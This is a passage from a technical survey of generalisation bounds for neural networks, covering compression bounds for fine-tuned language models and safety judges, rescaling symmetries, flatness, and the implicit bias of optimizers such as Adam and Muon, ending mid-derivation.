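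Language models choose tokens at random, which adds a second source of chance besides the draw of the problems. Zhu and colleagues generate random numbers in advance, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model. At each step, the model adds one of these numbers to each token's scaled score and picks the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but makes the answer a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model. Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound then apply to both sources of chance.

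### A compression bound worked through

Zhu and colleagues bound accuracy from below. Let n be the number of training problems, n₀ the size of a random sample of them on which they measure accuracy, and k the number of answers per problem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √( ln(3/δ) / 2n₀ ) − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2n )

The 2 ln C allows for encoding the length of the code itself.

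For mathematics, the student has 16 × 249 = 3,984 trained numbers, each rounded to one of five values. It takes 7,642 bits to encode which value each number has, 80 to store the five values, and 4 to record which of ten options the researchers chose for the number of values. The total is C = 7,726 bits.

Multiplying by ln 2 gives 5,355 nats. With δ = 0.05, the other two terms in the numerator add 17.9 and 4.1, for a total of 5,377. We divide this by 912,570, twice the number of training problems (456,285), and take the square root, which gives 0.077. With 64 answers per problem, the factor in front is 1.125, which raises the result to 0.086. The sample of 4,096 problems adds √(4.09/8,192) = 0.022. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 10.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy, so a student that solved 60% of the sampled problems would have a guaranteed accuracy of about 49%.

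The same calculation for writing database queries, with 7,987 bits and 2.5 million training problems, gives a gap of 6.0 points. This agrees with the published range of 6 to 11 points across four domains, which also include programming and general knowledge. The guaranteed accuracies exceed the original Qwen model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so they establish that fine-tuning improved performance on new problems from the same source.

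Holding out 4,096 problems as a test set would have given a tighter bound, with an allowance of about two points. The argument for the compression bound is that it allows training on every problem.

### What has to stay fixed

The theorem assumes that the base model, the placement of the trained numbers, the random matrices that connect them to the weights, the sampling temperature and the maximum answer length were all fixed in advance. The 7,726 bits measure how much information fine-tuning added to Qwen. They don't measure Qwen's own complexity or explain why its pretraining generalised.

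The base model must also be independent of the fine-tuning examples, and this condition may fail. The mathematics problems come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026. If its pretraining included those problems, the prior depends on the data and the proof no longer applies. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, state the condition for their own setting and report that they know of no such overlap, though outsiders would find this hard to check.

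The new problems must also come from the same distribution as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues give a separate bound for other distributions, but it requires a sample of problems from the new distribution, with answers that can be checked. If the model was chosen without looking at that sample, the bound no longer depends on the code length and becomes a test-set bound.

### Certifying a safety judge

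Lamb and colleagues study language models that judge whether another model's response is safe. They fine-tune five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of labelled examples.

Their most compact method, LoRA-GT, trains between one and four numbers per layer. Rounding these numbers requires a scale, a 16-bit number that converts the stored integers back into weights. For a judge with 32 layers and one 2-bit number per layer, the trained numbers take 64 bits, but a separate scale for each layer takes another 512. Sharing one scale across all layers reduces the total from 576 bits to 80, so everything the judge learned in fine-tuning fits in ten bytes.

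The table shows the range across the five judges. Each bound holds with 95% confidence. The last column gives the error of judges fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA, whose bounds were all 100%.

| Dataset | Examples | LoRA-GT bound | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
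| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds were within two points of the test error. But ordinary LoRA produced more accurate judges on all four datasets. Its bounds were vacuous because its codes were too long, at 0.8 to 28 million bits on BeaverTails. Someone choosing a judge by its bound would therefore pick a less accurate one. On Egida, the judges with non-vacuous bounds made at least a quarter more errors than the others, and some made about twice as many.

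How much to compress depends on the amount of data, because each bit adds more to the bound when there are fewer examples. With about 1,000 examples, rounding to 2 bits gave the best bounds on average. On the two larger datasets, 4 bits did better because the extra error from rounding to 2 bits outweighed the benefit of the smaller size. Trying several settings adds little to the bound, since recording which of 1,000 configurations was chosen takes only 10 bits.

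Lamb and colleagues also compared their compression bounds with bounds from held-out data. The compression bounds were tighter when very few examples were held out. The held-out bounds became the tighter ones once about 10% of the data was held out on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis.

### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

*Bound to Disagree* returns to the network that one actually wants to use. Call it f, and let h be a simpler surrogate with a good bound of its own. Whenever f makes an error, either h makes an error too or the two networks disagree. Therefore

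R(f) ≤ R(h) + (probability that f and h disagree)

An ordinary PAC-Bayes or compression bound limits the first term. We can bound the second, the true rate of disagreement, by applying the exact binomial calculation from the test-set bound to examples that neither network has trained on. These examples don't need labels because we only check whether the two networks' predictions differ. This works for any f, whatever its architecture or training method.

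A small convolutional network on MNIST had a test error of 0.5%, and a compressed surrogate gave a bound of 3.5%. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had a test error of 5.8%, and its bound was 35.1% with a compressed surrogate and 28.1% with a noisy one. A norm-based bound for the same ResNet-18 was about 4 × 10^21 percent.

The difference in accuracy between the two networks limits how low this method's certificate can go. The compressed surrogate misclassified 15.0% of test images and the target 5.8%, so they must disagree on at least 9.2%. The method adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, so even with better statistics the certificate for this pair could not fall below 24.2%.

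The tightest result on CIFAR-10, 17.4%, again relies on a test-set bound, because the surrogate was trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. With labels for the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement, one could test the ResNet-18 directly and bound its error at about 6.4%. The surrogate method is therefore mainly useful when unlabelled examples are plentiful and new labels are expensive.

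The same paper certifies two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, as classifiers of positive and negative Amazon reviews. It uses the Huber loss, a smooth measure of error capped here at 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss of 0.010 but a much weaker bound of 0.152, because its surrogate was less accurate. The surrogates keep the pretrained weights fixed and add about 2 kilobytes of trained information.

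### Where the tightness comes from

Lotfi and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper that compression alone can explain many of the ways neural networks generalise. Zhang and Louis tested this by plotting the parts of the paper's bound separately against training set size.

Zhang and Louis found that the training error of the quantised network accounts for much of the bound. Modern networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, but the quantised network's training error rises towards its test error as the number of examples increases. The KL divergence hardly changes with the number of examples for either MNIST or CIFAR-10. They conclude that the bound may reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises.

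One would expect both findings from a model with a small, fixed number of trainable values. Such a model can fit a small dataset closely but not a large one, so its training and test errors converge as data are added. Its code length depends mostly on the intrinsic dimension and the number of allowed values, which the researcher chooses, so the complexity term shrinks as 1/√n simply because n is in the denominator.

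Storing random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network described by a few thousand bits cannot have memorised them. If such a network classifies most of the training images correctly, the true labels must have a structure that a short description can capture. A short description combined with low training error therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, which a parameter count cannot do. In this bound, the difference can appear in the training error even if the KL divergence stays the same.

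Compression does not explain the original network, which fits nearly all its training data and is more accurate than its compressed version. Extending the argument to the original would require showing that ordinary training finds a function close to a compressible one. The CIFAR-10 surrogates suggest that the two are not very close, since disagreement added about 15 points to the bound. The claim that compression alone is sufficient therefore seems too strong for the networks people deploy.

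The KL divergence is not flat in every compression bound. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the student had 3,984 numbers in every domain, but its code took 3,426 bits for programming and 7,987 for database queries. In programming, more than 80% of the numbers were rounded to a single value near zero. The training error still dominates the bound when data are plentiful. Lamb and colleagues find the same for their two larger datasets, where the bound depends more on the judge's training error and the damage done by rounding than on the complexity penalty.

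### The optimizer's effect on a compression bound

None of the main experiments on compression bounds in these papers changes the optimizer while keeping accuracy the same. Zhang and Louis vary the dataset, the number of examples and the intrinsic dimension of the compression bound. Zhu and colleagues train every teacher with Adam and every student with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

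Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing whether the bound is fragile when they trained the compact student directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The guarantee was 15% lower on average, but training rewards were also about 10% lower on mathematics, the domain for which they plot them. Because the bound changed along with actual performance, this experiment doesn't settle the question.

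The formula gives some reason to expect stability, because multiplying every trained number by ten changes the stored scale but not the length of the code. Growth in the weights therefore does not by itself increase the complexity term. Using the same number of bits for every value would remove the optimizer's influence on this term completely. For the mathematics student, the code would take 12,036 bits whatever the trained values were, and the gap would increase from 10.9 to 13.0 points. The optimizer could still affect the bound through the accuracy of the compressed network.

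Bounds with Gaussian posteriors lack this protection, because their KL divergence grows with the distance that the optimizer moves the weights.

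## How can the weights change while the predictions stay the same?

Two ReLU networks can have very different weights and still make exactly the same predictions. We can enlarge a hidden unit's incoming weights and shrink its outgoing weights to match, or enlarge the weights that feed a normalisation layer without changing anything else. Most norm-based and PAC-Bayes measures change under this rescaling, and some grow by many orders of magnitude.

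### Rescaling a hidden unit

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). The small network from earlier computes 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₂). If we multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the rows of W_1 become (10, 20) and (0, 1), and the output weights become (0.3, 1). The network now computes 0.3·ReLU(10x₁ + 20x₂) + ReLU(x₂), which is the same function.

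The products along the four paths are still 3, 6, 0 and 1, so the path norm stays at 6.78. The product of spectral norms rises from 7.63 to about 23.4, and the parameter norm rises from 4 to about 22.4. The true Lipschitz constant is still 7.62, so the product of spectral norms now overestimates it by a factor of about three.

Rescaling whole layers has a different effect. If we multiply all of W_1 by 10 and divide all of W_2 by 10, the two spectral norms become 24.1 and 0.316. Their product is still 7.63, but the parameter norm rises to 24.5.

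### The effect on a PAC-Bayes bound

With equal noise on every weight and a prior centred at zero, the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Rescaling the single unit raises ‖w‖² from 16 to about 502. At σ = 0.05, this increases the KL divergence from 3,200 to about 100,400. With 50,000 training examples, the complexity term in McAllester's bound rises from 0.18 to 1.00, which makes the bound vacuous.

Keeping σ at 0.05 also makes the noisy network worse. On the input (1, 1), the first hidden unit now has a value of 30 instead of 3, so noise in its outgoing weight affects the output ten times as much. To first order, noise in all six weights gives the output a standard deviation of 0.27 before the rescaling and 1.5 after it. Reducing it to 0.27 again would require σ ≈ 0.009, and the KL divergence would then be about 3 million.

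Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a KL divergence does not depend on how the network is parametrised. If we applied the same rescaling to both the prior and the posterior, including their noise, the divergence would stay at 3,200. It rises in the example because we move the centre of the posterior but leave the prior and the equal noise unchanged. Rescaling-invariant PAC-Bayes bounds are designed to avoid this increase.

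### Which measures survive which change

Scaling all the weights of a ReLU network without biases changes its scores but not its predictions. Suppose the small network outputs the score of the correct class, and the only other class always scores zero. The margin on the input (1, 1) is then 10. Doubling every weight raises the margin to 40 and also multiplies the product of spectral norms and the path norm by four, so their ratios to the margin stay at 0.76 and 0.68. The parameter norm only doubles, so its ratio to the margin falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

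Dividing by the margin can't correct for rescaling a single unit, because the rescaling leaves the margin at 10. The ratio of the spectral product to the margin therefore rises from 0.76 to 2.34.

The table follows from the formulas for each measure. It assumes that the initial weights stay fixed and that the norms come from the raw weights, ignoring any normalisation layers. "Refitted" means choosing the largest σ that keeps the noisy training error at or below 10%.

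| Measure | Rescale one hidden unit | Rescale layers against each other | Scale all weights | Scale weights feeding a normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | same | same | same | same |
| Parameter norm | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Distance from initialisation | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Product of spectral norms | changes | same | changes | changes |
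| Product of spectral norms ÷ margin | changes | same | same | changes |
| Path norm | same | same | changes | changes |
| Path norm ÷ margin | same | same | same | changes |
| Inverse margin | same | same | changes | same |
| KL divergence, prior at zero, fixed σ | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| KL divergence, prior at zero, refitted σ | changes | changes | same | depends on the other weights |
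| Magnitude-aware flatness, 1/σ′ | same | same | same | same |

Setting aside the small constant ε, magnitude-aware flatness survives all four changes because its noise grows and shrinks with each weight.

A measure can pass every test in the table and still be useless for predicting generalisation. For example, the number of parameters passes them all, but it is the same whether a network trains on true labels or random ones.

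### Sharp minima that generalise

Dinh and colleagues used these rescalings to challenge the idea that flat minima explain good generalisation. They found problems with all three definitions of flatness they examined for ReLU networks.

One definition of sharpness uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Large eigenvalues indicate sharp directions. If we multiply the first layer by α and divide the second by α, the second derivatives for the first layer fall by a factor of α² and those for the second layer rise by α². So for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there is another with the same predictions whose Hessian has a largest eigenvalue as large as we like.

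The small network shows the same effect when we rescale only one unit. Let the loss be ½(f(x) − 10)² on the single input (1, 1), where the network outputs exactly 10. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is 30 before the rescaling and about 903 after it.

Ignoring a few very sharp directions may not avoid the problem, because in deeper networks rescaling can make many eigenvalues of the Hessian large at once. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, rescaling can make at least r − m of those eigenvalues exceed any chosen value.

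Another definition, ε-sharpness, measures how much the loss can rise within a distance ε of the minimum. We can make it large by shrinking the first layer until its length is ε and enlarging the second layer to compensate. A network whose first layer is all zeros is then within distance ε. That network gives the same output for every input, so the loss can rise at least to that of the best constant prediction. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a version of ε-sharpness that searches only a random subspace.

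The last definition is the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. In a network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite for every minimum where neither weight matrix is zero. If the two layers have the same number of weights, rescaling turns a small region of low loss into infinitely many non-overlapping copies of equal volume. If the numbers differ, rescaling can make the copies arbitrarily large. These minima are all equally flat by this definition, so it can't be used to rank them.

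These proofs show that sharp minima can generalise well, but not that ordinary training finds such minima. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that minima that generalise well tend to be flatter in experiments. They object that flatness is meaningless as an explanation until someone specifies the parameters and how to compare their scales.

Later researchers tried to supply such a comparison. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the flatness measure by the squared norm of the weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers but not single units. For the first layer of the small network, rescaling one unit raises the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues times the squared norm from 120 to about 1,090. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that its measure for a layer stays the same even if each unit is rescaled by a different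 factor, as long as all the weights into a unit share that factor.

### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation takes a unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. If a unit's values on three examples are 1, 3 and 5, they become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after the division. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 changes the original values to 10, 30 and 50, but the normalised values stay the same, so no other weight has to shrink to keep the predictions the same.

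The ReLU rescalings leave the path norm unchanged, but rescaling the weights that feed a normalisation layer changes it if it is computed from the raw weights. Zhang (2025) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, that all norm-based measures lose most or all of their meaning in networks with normalisation layers.

Weight normalisation, a related method, divides each weight vector by its own length. Dinh and colleagues conclude that, with this method, every minimum has equivalent minima that are as sharp as we like and others that are as flat as we like, which is a stronger result than theirs for ReLU networks.

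### Replacing weight decay with a growing learning rate

With suitable learning rates, two training runs can make the same predictions at every step even though their weights differ. When every trainable weight feeds a normalisation layer, the loss satisfies L(cθ) = L(θ) for any c > 0. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient at cθ is 1/c times the gradient at θ. If the weights are 10 times larger, the gradients are 10 times smaller, so the learning rate must be 100 times larger to turn the weight vector by the same angle.

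Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, used this fact to replace weight decay with a growing learning rate. Without momentum, an ordinary step with learning rate η and weight decay λ is

θ_{t+1} = ρθ_t − ηg(θ_t), where ρ = 1 − λη

and g is the gradient of the loss. Now define larger weights θ̃_t = θ_t/ρ^t. Dividing the step by ρ^(t+1) and using g(θ_t) = ρ^(−t)·g(θ̃_t) gives

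θ̃_{t+1} = θ̃_t − ηρ^(−2t−1)·g(θ̃_t)

This is gradient descent with no weight decay and an exponentially growing learning rate. If the two runs use the same batches, the weights θ̃_t and θ_t point in the same direction at every step, so the runs produce the same function.

With momentum μ, the factor ρ gives way to α, the larger solution of α² − (1 + μ − λη)α + μ = 0. Zhang and Louis generalise the result by keeping some of the weight decay. They allow any α from that solution up to 1, with the schedules

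η̃_t = ηα^(−2t−1)

λ̃_t = α^(2t−1)·( α² − (1 + μ − λη)α + μ )/η

and a correction to the weight decay at the first step. The weights are then θ̃_t = α^(−t)θ_t. Setting α = 1 gives back the original run, and the smallest value in this range removes weight decay from every step after the first.

With a momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the smallest allowed α is about 0.999498, so 0.9995 is just within the range. After 10,000 steps, or about 26 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, the weights are 0.9995^(−10,000) ≈ 149 times larger than in the ordinary run. The learning rate has grown to about 2,200, while the weight decay coefficient has fallen from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰.

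Both runs have the same predictions, margins and test error. But the parameter norm is 149 times larger in the second run, and a KL divergence with fixed σ and a prior centred at zero is about 22,000 times larger. If ten layers each grow in this way, the product of their spectral norms increases by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

Li and Arora tried the method on a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. During the first phase of training, the learning rate grew by 48% per epoch, and the norm of the convolutional layer they tracked grew exponentially, as predicted. They froze the output layer because no normalisation follows it. They also froze the gains and shifts of batch normalisation because training them could make the numbers too large for 32-bit arithmetic. If the original schedule cuts its learning rate partway through training, exact equivalence requires a one-time correction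 to the momentum, but omitting it hardly affected performance.

### The experiment on MNIST

Zhang and Louis used the equivalence to test generalisation measures. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST using SGD with momentum, with a normalisation layer after each hidden linear layer and a frozen output layer. They varied how fast the learning rate grew, with and without weight decay, and stopped training according to the cross-entropy loss.

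The test error stayed close to 10% throughout. The PAC-Bayes measures and the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude, and dividing the path norm by the margin did not prevent this.

An error of 10% is high for MNIST, but this matters little for the path norm because the theorem already guarantees the result in exact arithmetic. The experiment mainly confirms that the equivalence holds well enough on a computer. Unlike an ordinary comparison of optimizers, it rules out a change in the classifier as the reason the measures grow. However, it doesn't show how much of this growth occurs in normal training, which uses learning rates far below the thousands.

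The increase in the PAC-Bayes measures is harder to interpret. If all the weights that receive noise grow by the same factor, the network can tolerate proportionally larger noise, and ‖w‖/σ stays the same. The measure would still rise if the frozen output layer also received noise, because its weights do not grow and would limit σ. An upper limit on the search for σ would have a similar effect. The size of the increase may therefore depend on how the noise is chosen as well as on the symmetry.

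### Folding normalisation into the weights

Jiang and colleagues used batch normalisation in all their networks because training could not reliably reach a low loss without it. Before computing any measure, they removed the normalisation layers by merging each one into the convolution before it, citing Dinh and colleagues' warning about reparameterisation.

This is possible because batch normalisation uses a fixed mean m and standard deviation s once training is over. With gain a and shift b, a unit with weights w computes

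a·(w·x − m)/s + b = (a/s)·w·x + (b − a·m/s)

The right-hand side is an ordinary unit with weights (a/s)·w. If w grows 149-fold, so does s, and these merged weights stay the same. For networks with batch normalisation, the growing learning rate therefore has no effect on measures computed from the merged weights.

The method does not work for layer normalisation, which is common in language models. Layer normalisation computes a new mean and standard deviation for each input, so no fixed set of weights can replace it.

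The folded network is an ordinary ReLU network, so it still has the other symmetries. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's predictions. As in the small network, this changes the parameter norm, the product of spectral norms and the KL divergence with equal noise.

The path norm divided by the margin does better because, after folding, all four changes in the table leave it the same, at least for networks without biases. If it differs between networks trained with two optimizers, these rescalings cannot be the reason. But the two networks may still compute the same function, because paths whose contributions to the output cancel still add to the path norm.

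## Why do different optimizers arrive at different norms?

Two optimizers can arrive at different norms even without rescaling, because they find different functions. Many choices of weights fit the same training data, and each optimizer tends towards particular ones, a tendency called its implicit bias. In idealised settings, gradient descent favours solutions with a small Euclidean norm, Adam favours those whose largest weight is small in magnitude, and Muon favours those with small spectral norms. Ordinary training violates several assumptions behind these results.

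### One training point, three solutions

One example is a linear model with 100 weights and a single training point. The point's first coordinate is 10, the other 99 are 1, and the target is 10. Training starts from zero weights and reduces the squared error in small steps.

The gradient is always a multiple of the input x, so gradient descent keeps the weights proportional to x. It stops at w = 10x/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² = 199. Sign descent, an idealised version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves all the weights by the same amount and stops when each equals 10/109. Adam with ε = 0 moves in the same direction here, because dividing by √v_t cancels the factor of 10 in the first coordinate's gradient. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is always the first weight.

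| Method | Sum of absolute weights | Euclidean norm | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient descent | 5.48 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Sign descent | 9.17 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

All three solutions fit the training point exactly, and each has the smallest possible value of a different norm. A measure proportional to the Euclidean norm would be 29% larger for sign descent than for gradient descent. If the measure used the largest weight instead, it would be 5.5 times larger for gradient descent.

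These models also make different predictions on new data. For an input with first coordinate 10 and zeros elsewhere, the coordinate descent model predicts 10, the gradient descent model 5.0 and the sign descent model 0.9.

### Why the weights keep growing

Training with squared error can stop at finite weights, but cross-entropy has no such stopping point once the network classifies every training example correctly. For example, with one weight w and one training example whose margin is w, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−w) when w is large. Gradient descent on e^(−w), taken in small steps from w = 0, increases w at the rate e^(−w), so w = ln(1 + t) after time t. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls a thousandfold and the weight doubles from 6.9 to 13.8.

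Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general version for linear classifiers. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size gives

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the support vector machine's solution, the vector with the smallest Euclidean norm that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights' norm therefore grows without limit, while their direction approaches that of ŵ.

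The direction follows from the exponential in the loss. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−margin), so an example with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with margin 20. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins matter, and the weight vector becomes a combination of them. The direction converges slowly because its error shrinks as 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Most training runs therefore stop well before the direction has settled.

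Two training runs can reach different norms just because the weights grew more in one than in the other. If the direction of the weights stays fixed in a ReLU network without biases, reducing the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ roughly doubles both the margins and the product of the layers' spectral norms. Dividing this product by the margin corrects for the growth, but not for differences in the direction of the weights, which also depends on the optimizer.

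### Which margin each optimizer maximises

Gradient descent takes the step that reduces the loss most, to first order, among all steps of a given Euclidean length. Sign descent takes the best step among those that change no weight by more than η, and Muon with exact orthogonalisation takes the best step among those with spectral norm at most η. For linear classifiers, researchers have proved that each method tends to maximise the smallest training margin relative to the norm that limits its steps.

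*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with a two-by-two weight matrix W and one training point, whose margin is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. Gradient descent reaches a margin of 1 with diagonal weights of 0.4 and 0.2, while exact Muon reaches it with 1/3 and 1/3. Muon's solution has the smaller spectral norm, 0.33 against 0.40, but the larger Frobenius norm, 0.47 against 0.45.

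The spectral margin bound multiplies the spectral norms by a correction for the rest of each matrix. If we treat each optimizer's solution as a single layer, the correction is 1.5 for gradient descent and 2 for Muon. Muon's solution has the smaller spectral norm, but its full spectral complexity is 0.67, compared with 0.60 for gradient descent, so a smaller spectral norm does not guarantee a smaller bound.

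Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the theory to a class of neural networks. They prove that gradient descent with momentum has a bias towards a large Euclidean margin and Adam towards a large margin relative to the largest weight. For Muon, the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. The theorem has several assumptions:

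- There are two classes, and the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does.
- Training uses the full dataset at every step, infinitesimally small steps and no weight decay.
- The network's output is a smooth function of the weights, and multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Squared-ReLU networks without biases qualify, but ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth.
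- The learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that the steps could add up to an infinite distance. For Adam, it must never increase.
- The weights stay away from zero, and their direction converges to one with a positive margin on every training example.
- Muon orthogonalises exactly. Adam has ε = 0, its average of squared gradients has at least as long a memory as its average of gradients, and no gradient entry is near zero during a short initial period.

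Even then, the limit only satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. A network can satisfy them without having the largest possible margin.

The proof would cover ordinary ReLU networks if every unit eventually stayed active or stayed inactive on each training example. This condition appeared to fail when Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images. As predicted, gradient descent still reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest margins relative to the size of the largest weight.

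Gronich and Vardi analyse the usual combination of Muon for weight matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters. They show that the relevant norm is the larger of two quantities: the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix, multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's, and the largest of the remaining parameters. Changing only the ratio of the learning rates therefore changes the norm that training favours.

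### Adam with a constant learning rate

A constant learning rate violates the theorem's condition on the schedule, and Gronich and Vardi (2026) find in *Watch Your Step* that this can change Adam's bias. For deep linear networks with L layers and a learning rate proportional to t^α, they prove that no fixed norm describes Adam's solutions if α is greater than 1/L − 1/2. This includes a constant rate (α = 0) when the network has more than two layers.

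Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. With the decay rate β₂ at its usual value of 0.999, this average can shrink by at most 0.1% per step. If the learning rate is constant or falls slowly, the squared gradients eventually shrink slightly faster than that, so the average still depends on much earlier, larger gradients. The divisors for the weights then settle into fixed proportions, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight.

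In this regime, Adam is biased towards a weighted Euclidean margin, with weights set by the path training takes. Two runs with the same optimizer and data can therefore be biased towards different norms if their initial network weights differ. The margin result also covers ReLU networks without bias terms. The loss eventually falls at a rate that depends mainly on β₂. With β₂ = 0.999, it drops tenfold about every 4,600 steps, whatever the base learning rate.

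Gronich and Vardi tested how the schedule affects three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 MNIST images. Schedules that decayed faster gave larger margins relative to the largest weight, as predicted. With the common default ε = 10⁻⁸, ε should eventually dominate the divisor and push Adam towards the ordinary Euclidean margin. Late in training, the margins for the faster-decaying schedules began to shift in that direction, but the ranking of the schedules did not change.

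### When practical Muon loses its spectral bias

Muon can also behave like gradient descent. The practical version divides the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant ε, then applies five rounds of the Newton–Schulz polynomial. When the norm is much smaller than ε, the divisor is close to ε, so all the singular values are tiny after the division. The five rounds then multiply every singular value by about the same factor, 3.4445⁵ ≈ 485, instead of bringing them all close to 1, so the step is nearly proportional to the gradient.

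Wu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers on separable data and small enough constant step sizes, practical Muon converges to the same direction as gradient descent. The proof relies on Muon's update becoming nearly proportional to the matrix it orthogonalises. With the default ε = 10⁻⁷, this happens only once the matrix's norm is well below 10⁻⁷/485 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, at the end of a very long run. Few training runs are likely to get that far, so this convergence probably has little effect on the norms of networks trained in the usual way.

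Setting ε to zero does not necessarily restore the spectral bias. In the two-by-two example, the ratio of the two diagonal weights is 1 under exact Muon and 2 under gradient descent. Five rounds of the usual polynomial with ε = 0 give a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, which matches neither. Wu and colleagues can recover the spectral bias by using a cubic polynomial instead and increasing the number of rounds during training, but their formula requires 69 rounds by the millionth step.

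### Mini-batches

Most of these theorems assume that every step uses the full training set. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, study smaller batches in linear multi-class classification, using methods that normalise each step, such as sign descent and Muon. Their worst-case guarantee of successful classification without momentum requires each batch to contain the whole training set, and they construct a dataset on which such a method fails with smaller batches.

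Normalisation discards the size of the gradient. A batch of well-classified examples has a very small gradient, but after normalisation it moves the weights as far as a batch of badly classified ones. Plain SGD does not normalise the gradient, and earlier work found that it retains its Euclidean bias with mini-batches if the steps are small enough.

Momentum helps because it averages gradients across batches before normalising them. Li and colleagues prove that it brings the margin close to the maximum, and that the shortfall shrinks with larger batches or a longer average. They recover the full-batch bias exactly with variance reduction, which corrects each mini-batch gradient using a full gradient computed at the start of the epoch, but convergence is slower. They also show, on a constructed dataset, that the method can converge to a fundamentally different solution when it uses one example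 per batch and no momentum.

### A larger margin does not always mean better generalisation

More than one solution may maximise the spectral margin. If the only training example has margin W₁₁, every weight matrix W = diag(1, c) with −1 ≤ c ≤ 1 has spectral norm 1 and margin 1.

*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares gradient descent with spectral descent (exact Muon without momentum) on matrix-valued inputs. Each input contains a signal shared by its class and a perturbation unique to that example, which the classifier can use to memorise its label. In one simulation, each of the 100 training labels had a 45% chance of being wrong, and both methods fitted all 100.

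When the perturbations shared a common direction, spectral descent generalised almost perfectly and gradient descent was close to chance. When the perturbations were spread over many directions, with nothing else changed, gradient descent generalised substantially better than spectral descent. Predicting which solution will have the lower risk therefore requires knowing about the data as well as the norm each optimizer favours.

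### Weight decay

Weight decay stops the unlimited growth by shrinking the weights at every step. For optimizers whose steps have a limited size, it also puts a cap on the norm. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, analyse updates of the form

W_{t+1} = W_t + η(O_t − λW_t)

where λ is the weight decay and O_t is the optimizer's step before scaling by the learning rate η. This is decoupled weight decay, because the shrinkage does not pass through the optimizer's normalisation. If the norm of O_t is at most b, the triangle inequality gives

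‖W_{t+1}‖ − b/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W_t‖ − b/λ)

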